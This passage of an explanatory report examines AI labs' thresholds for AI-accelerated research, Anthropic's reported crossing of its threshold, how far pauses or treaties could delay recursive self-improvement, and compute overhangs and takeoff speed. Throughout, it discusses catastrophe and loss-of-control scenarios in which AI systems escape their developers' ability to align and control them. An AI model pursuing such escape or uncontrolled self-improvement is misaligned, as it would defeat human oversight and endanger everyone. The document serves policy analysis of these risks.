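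| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
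| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security against well-organised criminals and insiders |
| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Security against most ordinary operations by leading state hackers |

Google DeepMind also planned to review the case for safety before large-scale internal use of such models. Of these thresholds, only OpenAI's "Critical" level calls for a halt, and it is much harder to reach than a doubling of the pace. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

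Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of progress in one year. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold, or 81-fold at double the rate. The company compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

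Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough. In Greenblatt's formula, with compute fixed, software would then improve 1.5 times as fast. If software accounts for half of overall progress, overall progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. The February wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) could be read either way, but in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of AI progress as a whole.

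### How Anthropic met its threshold

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen no other evidence. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it, which is how the company later met its threshold.

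By August, it was much harder to tell whether the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic publicly put the acceleration below twofold but, according to Brinsa, added in the confidential version of its report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR also thought the company's July models might have crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. One indicator was at 1.97, so a small measurement error could change the answer.

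Anthropic then changed its position within about two weeks. Zinner traced the changes through successive versions of the prospectus for its stock market listing:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it acknowledged that this had already occurred in the past, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
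- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

METR published its assessment between the second and third versions, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Cotra was describing the direction of the company's research, while Anthropic was assessing a single model.

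The policy counts an expected doubling because benchmark scores show faster progress only after researchers have done the work that produced it. But outsiders can't check a forecast as they can a score, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

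### What changed afterwards?

Little has visibly changed so far. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Its policy page still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

Anthropic's planned responses to the threshold do not include a pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic says it will grade itself against these goals but does not consider them hard commitments. Some of the responses were already under way, as Anthropic had launched the security research projects by April, seven months before it met the threshold.

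The clearest new obligation may be outside review. Anthropic must have an independent organisation review any risk report that covers a model crossing the threshold if the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. It is unclear whether this now applies, because Anthropic's announcement was about future models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request a review. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

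An earlier version of the policy might have required more, because it committed Anthropic to reducing the risks of its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. In February, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. One of those recommendations is that developers at this threshold make a strong argument that neither thieves, employees nor the AI systems themselves will cause a catastrophe. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

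*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, accepts that the move away from hard commitments will upset some people. It also says that Anthropic could always have revised the old commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If so, the earlier promise to pause was weaker than many people assumed.

Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The February version adds that if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. Neither promise applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to keep going is greatest. Anthropic says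 it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

### How much delay can one company buy?

A company that slows down alone can delay self-improvement by no more than its lead over its rivals. If the leading company is three months ahead and stops completely, while its rivals continue at the speed it would have kept, they reach its current level in three months, and every later advance arrives three months late. If the company only halves its pace, its rivals take six months to overtake it, but the eventual delay is still three months.

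The leading AI companies have short leads. Around the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the frontier on average, and Chinese models about seven. These gaps may have changed since then, and nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead their unreleased models are.

The delay could be much longer if AI has sped up the leader's research more than its rivals'. Suppose a milestone is 24 months away at the old pace, but the leader is moving twice as fast and would reach it in 12. The table shows how much later a rival would reach the milestone if the leader stopped. The rival's distance behind the leader is also measured in months of progress at the old pace.

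| Rival's pace, compared with the old pace | Delay if the rival is 3 months behind | Delay if the rival is 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 1.5 times | 6 months | 9 months |
| The same | 15 months | 19 months |

Rivals have probably sped up too. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and OpenAI also reports that its agents do more of its research. So a delay of a few months seems more likely than one of over a year. If all the American companies stopped, the seven-month column would be a better guide, provided Chinese developers could keep up their pace without American models to learn from.

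A pause might last longer if rivals had been copying the leader's ideas. But it might be shorter, because the leader's researchers and rented chips could move to companies that were still racing. A company could instead wait to pause until it had a dangerous system to study, then use the months of its lead for safety work. This would add little delay, but the time might be especially valuable.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

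Because one company can achieve little alone, Anthropic has argued for a slowdown across the industry. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as writing that an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing", since it would give people more time to deal with the consequences. Brinsa reports that Dario Amodei went further in September 2026, arguing that AI was increasingly building its own successors and calling on the industry to slow down.

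Anthropic's prospectus shows how hard a deliberate delay would be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as committing the company to let in outside evaluators, but not as committing it to slow down unless the rest of the industry does. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A company can sincerely want a general slowdown and still race until one happens, but its investors are funding it to race.

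In November 2025, OpenAI also wrote that safety research should inform global decisions, including whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems capable of recursive self-improvement. It added that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems that they can't reliably align and control. This condition would permit fully autonomous research if the safety problem were solved, but it doesn't specify who would decide whether it had been.

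The government commitments reported so far could support a limit but do not set one. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, six companies will set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. An auditor could check whether a company keeps its own promises. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web.

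Some commentators want governments to gather more information first. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. A subpoena could give lawmakers the evidence that the company redacted from METR's assessment.

### What would a binding limit involve?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one of the most detailed treaty proposals in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of what GPT-4 used and a five-hundredth of what Grok 4 did. Members would have to register any group of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips and let inspectors monitor it. Sixteen chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed would take about five years to reach the limit, so groups too small to require registration would pose little risk of breaking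 it.

The proposal also restricts research into better methods, because a fixed cap on compute allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a training run at the limit could match Grok 4 in less than six years. If restrictions slowed that growth to 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 15 years. Both could take longer, because some efficiency gains appear only at large scale.

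Research is much harder to inspect than chips, since a small group can develop an idea on ordinary computers and keep it secret. Existing models are already more capable than anything developers could soon train under the limit, and they could help with secret research unless the treaty also controlled their use.

A conditional pause would state in advance what had to happen before work resumed. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Countries could also agree to stop only if AI progress passed a measurable speed, but it would be difficult to agree whether it had. Experts with access to confidential data could not agree whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold in July, and rival governments would have much stronger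 reasons to disagree.

### Is the delay worth its cost?

Supporters of a coordinated limit argue that it could delay self-improvement by years, while a company acting alone could delay it only by months. No developer would have to fall behind, because rivals would stop together. Researchers could use the extra time to learn how to check an AI's goals, and governments could prepare for AI's effects on work and security. Even an imperfect agreement could help if it slowed the largest developers and made secret projects smaller and more expensive.

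Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded the company Mechanize, argued against deliberate delay in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He warned that a brief pause could become an indefinite one, which he considered much more harmful. As chips and algorithms improved, more people would be able to build powerful AI, so enforcing the pause would require increasingly intrusive global controls. Meanwhile, people would go without the medical advances and wealth that AI could bring.

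The two sides disagree about whether a year of delay would improve safety enough to outweigh the lives that earlier AI could save. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about six million more deaths. If a year of delay lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about eight million lives on average, counting only people alive today. But delay may reduce that risk very little if researchers can learn only from more capable systems that the limit forbids them to build, or if secret projects continue without safeguards.

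The strongest objection to a treaty today is that no institutions yet exist to inspect data centres and judge whether research is dangerous, while the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A treaty that took three years to negotiate would come too late if that forecast is right. Governments could save time by registering chips and testing inspection methods before they agree on any limit.

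## Would a delay make the later takeoff slower?

A delay could make the later takeoff faster than it would have been otherwise, if resources such as compute keep growing in the meantime. Suppose AI stops improving for five years because researchers lack one idea, while the world's stock of chips triples every year. When someone finds the idea, companies will have 3⁵, or about 240, times as much compute to use on it. They could quickly train much larger models and run 240 times as many AI researchers. This build-up of resources is called an overhang.

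Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, 240 times the compute would make it about 46 times as fast, so a takeoff that would have lasted a year would take about eight days. The takeoff would probably last longer than that, because extra chips speed up only some of the steps in developing a model.

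The chips might also never accumulate, because companies buy them expecting better AI to pay for them, and a long plateau would probably reduce sales. The table starts just after a year in which the stock of chips tripled. It assumes that a dollar buys 49% more computing power each year, and it ignores chips that wear out.

| Spending on chips during the five years | Compute when the idea arrives | Length of a takeoff that would otherwise last a year |
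|---|---|---|
| Rises fast enough to keep tripling the stock | 240 times | 8 days |
| Stays level | 14 times | 2 months |
| Halves at once, then stays level | 7 times | 3 months |
| Stops | No change | 1 year |

Investors could come back once the idea worked, and each dollar might then buy seven times as much computing power as before the plateau. But large data centres take years to build, so this part of the catch-up would be gradual.

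### Byrnes's late but sudden takeoff

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) expects a jump even if nobody has stockpiled chips. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, but a different, more brain-like design will, probably 5 to 25 years after he wrote.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. People invented farming, science and computers with essentially one brain design, though evolution hadn't prepared them for any of these. He infers that a fairly simple learning algorithm can produce general intelligence and that nobody has discovered it yet. An AI that used this algorithm could figure out an unfamiliar job for itself, as a person does.

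He guesses that such an AI could learn from scratch on a single gaming graphics card, though he expects researchers to use something like ten H100 chips. He expects that getting from a version that seems irrelevant to a superintelligent one would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most two calendar years. A single training run might even be enough. He says the *AI 2027* scenario assumed millions of person-years for the same step.

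The gap would be so small because of how the AI learns. Language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to a human level but not easily beyond it. A brain-like AI would have to build up its ability itself, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes argues that any obstacle to superintelligence would already have kept the AI from doing anything impressive, so by the time people noticed the AI, most of the work of reaching superintelligence would be done.

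The system would be easy to improve (Bostrom would say its "recalcitrance" was low), so the takeoff could be fast even if people did all the research. A dead end for language models would therefore delay the takeoff without slowing it. A chip shortage would hardly affect it, and rules for giant data centres would not cover most of the tens of thousands of groups able to train such a system. Byrnes thinks a cautious group with a large lead could lengthen the takeoff by months, but not years.

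One of Byrnes's predictions already looks doubtful. He expected language models to remain research aids, comparable to a search engine or a software library. He also cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that can stay unsolved however much people want the answer. Claude has since helped to prove it, which suggests that existing AI could do much of the search for a new design. That would bring the discovery forward, but Byrnes's argument is about what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

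### Would a new design need years of tuning?

Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment on Byrnes's post that weaker versions would come first. An early brain-like AI might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Companies would run it in large data centres and combine it with language models. Greenblatt expects it to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

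Greenblatt also interprets AlphaZero differently, estimating that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play at Go takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, that increase would take roughly two to four years. However, a 240-fold overhang would cover most of that range at once, so his reply is weaker if companies still have large data centres when the new design arrives.

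Another commenter pointed out that evolution builds brains in small steps, each of which has to be useful. If the brain's algorithm combines 20 separate innovations, researchers might find them one at a time and get a slightly better AI from each. Byrnes answered that a partly brain-like AI might do only what language models could already do, and so attract little attention until it was nearly complete.

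The history of language models gives some idea of how long tuning takes. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* attributes most of that time to scaling up, which companies wouldn't have to repeat. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes examined nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of:

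- a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware
- a factor of 8 from better data
- a factor of 5 from better learning algorithms
- a factor of 2.5 from software that makes better use of the chips

Only the last two factors, which multiply to 12.5 over seven years, resemble the tuning a new design would need. The breakdown is a guess, but if it is roughly right, a company with 240 times the compute could do without most of that tuning at first.

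Astral Codex Ten expects that if scaling stopped working, companies would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, and progress would then resume from where it had stopped, at its old pace, without a jump. Because the transformer is nine years old, a rule of thumb gives even odds of an equally important advance within the next nine years, and a 25% chance within three. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that there have rarely been sudden improvements in architecture that work with far less compute than the leading models use.

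Fibre-optic cables are a possible precedent for a jump in progress once a missing idea is found. According to Jeffrey Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), their performance stalled before the fourth generation, which needed three changes at once, then rose quickly back to its old trend. If AI did the same, it would progress faster than its old pace until it had made up the lost years.

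### How different delays affect the takeoff

| Cause of the delay | Main effect | What could still cause a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Poor returns to scaling | Slows the takeoff, because each advance needs much more compute | A better method that arrives after companies have built huge data centres |
| A missing idea | Postpones the takeoff | Chips bought during the wait, or a design that needs few of them |
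| Scarce compute | Slows the takeoff for as long as the shortage lasts | A stock of methods that work only at a larger scale |
| Scarce data | Slows the takeoff, mainly in work without quick checks | A method that learns from few examples, applied to records that companies already have |
| Human bottlenecks | Lengthen the intermediate period | AI that takes over the last human tasks together |
| A pause on large training runs | Postpones the takeoff | Chips and untested methods that accumulate during the pause |
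| A cap on the total stock of chips | Slows the takeoff while the cap lasts | Methods that need more chips than the cap allows |

A shortage of compute is the most reliable way to slow a takeoff, because it leaves no idle chips and ends gradually as new factories open. A shortage of data could end more abruptly, because a better learning method would help in many fields at once.

Human bottlenecks can give a misleading impression of safety. Suppose people still do a tenth of the original work and AI does the rest 100 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, research runs about nine times as fast as without AI. If a new model then does the last tenth 100 times as fast too, research runs 100 times as fast as without AI, about an 11-fold jump from one model to the next. The change would be smoother if AI took over the tasks one by one, or if a shortage of experiments kept research from going that fast.

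### Does a pause create an overhang?

A pause on training stops models from improving, but chipmakers can keep making chips, which could make a later takeoff faster. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* gives this as one reason why hardly anyone in a 2023 debate defended the six-month pause that a well-known open letter had requested. The worry seems exaggerated for such a short pause. If the chip stock tripled every year, it would grow only 1.7-fold in six months, which would make a later takeoff about 1.5 times as fast by the AI Futures Project's estimate. The effect could be very large after a pause of several years.

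Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of a technology whose progress stopped for outside reasons and then caught up with its earlier trend. The land speed record came closest. Significant progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose rapidly for two years but did not quite return to its old trend.

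He suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and talented people and investors move elsewhere while it lasts. A ban on AI progress would also slow the improvement of chips, because AI accounts for much of the demand for advanced chips, whereas record-breaking cars had almost no effect on the market for jet engines. CeSIA notes that data centres might stockpile chips during a short pause.

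AI could still be an exception. A reader of AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's article, objected that progress in many technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited mainly by compute, which keeps getting cheaper. Demand for chips might also stay high if companies could still sell access to existing models during the pause.

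AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if companies can catch up to where they would have been without it, after the limit ends suddenly or they evade it. They may not catch up fully, because a training run of 10²⁸ operations would probably go better for a company that had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Regulators could also reduce the risk by raising the limit gradually.

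The most detailed recent dispute concerns the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought objects that the plan stops software progress in about 2030 but lets compute grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2033, Forethought argues, an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times as fast as without the delay, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and take less than a day.

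The plan calls for destroying the new computing power if the deal fails. Daniel Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each side could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the two countries could build the data centres abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This would remove most of the overhang if it worked. But each government would have to trust that its rival couldn't disable the switches, and in a crisis it would have to use the switches it held.

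Growing compute can undermine a pause even while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that stops and a rival six months behind that might secretly continue. If the rival started cheating immediately, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it started after two years, with compute doubling every six months, it would need only 5.7 months, which leaves the leader less time to detect the cheating and respond. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months, or 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures are illustrative, but both periods are shorter than the five-year complete pause in *AI 2040*.

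Stopping the growth of the chip stock would avoid this problem. Research could continue, and companies could use most of the better methods as they found them, so fewer would pile up unused. If the limit ended, companies would still need years to build new data centres. But customers and safety researchers would also have to manage with the existing chips.

### What is a longer intermediate period worth?

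More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. A slower pace lets developers find a fault in one model and fix it in the next. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that safety research needs time at every stage, even if AI does most of the work.

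Institutions also need time to assess AI progress and respond to it. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration about a year after it began. A six-month takeoff would be over before a similar assessment appeared, while a five-year takeoff would leave time to act on several. In a slower takeoff, governments could also see which jobs AI was changing and which safeguards had failed, so they wouldn't have to base every rule on forecasts.

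However, the world would spend those years with AI that is already dangerous. If the cost of using a given ability keeps falling 13-fold a year, a task that costs $10,000 at the start would cost about $770 after one year and less than $5 after three. Criminals and small states could then afford abilities that only a few companies had at first. CeSIA adds that a slow takeoff gives more developers time to catch up with the leader. This makes one company less likely to gain overwhelming power, but it also means more developers have to agree before anyone can safely slow down.

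*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how these effects compete. It separates the danger of having a powerful AI in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which comes with each advance. In the model, going more slowly adds months of the first danger without reducing the second, unless safety research reduces both.

In Gan's main scenario, an 18-month takeoff carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan tests a rule that reserves 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which lengthens the takeoff to 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. Across ten versions of the model in which the research helps, similar rules lower that chance by 15 to 71 points. Nobody has measured how much safety research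 reduces the risk, so we can't tell from the model which result is closer to the truth.

In this model, an overhang can even reduce the danger. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points, because the extra compute lets developers pass through the later, more dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance, because the world then spends the extra year with a more dangerous AI. The benefit of an early pause depends on assuming that rushing doesn't make each advance disproportionately riskier, but people who worry about overhangs fear that it does.

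The value of extra time also depends on what causes the delay. If a chip shortage causes it, researchers can study systems much like the ones that will follow. If Byrnes is right that a new design will replace language models, much of what they learn from today's systems may not apply. He therefore recommends studying the brain now, since a brain-like AI might become superintelligent before anyone has time to test it.
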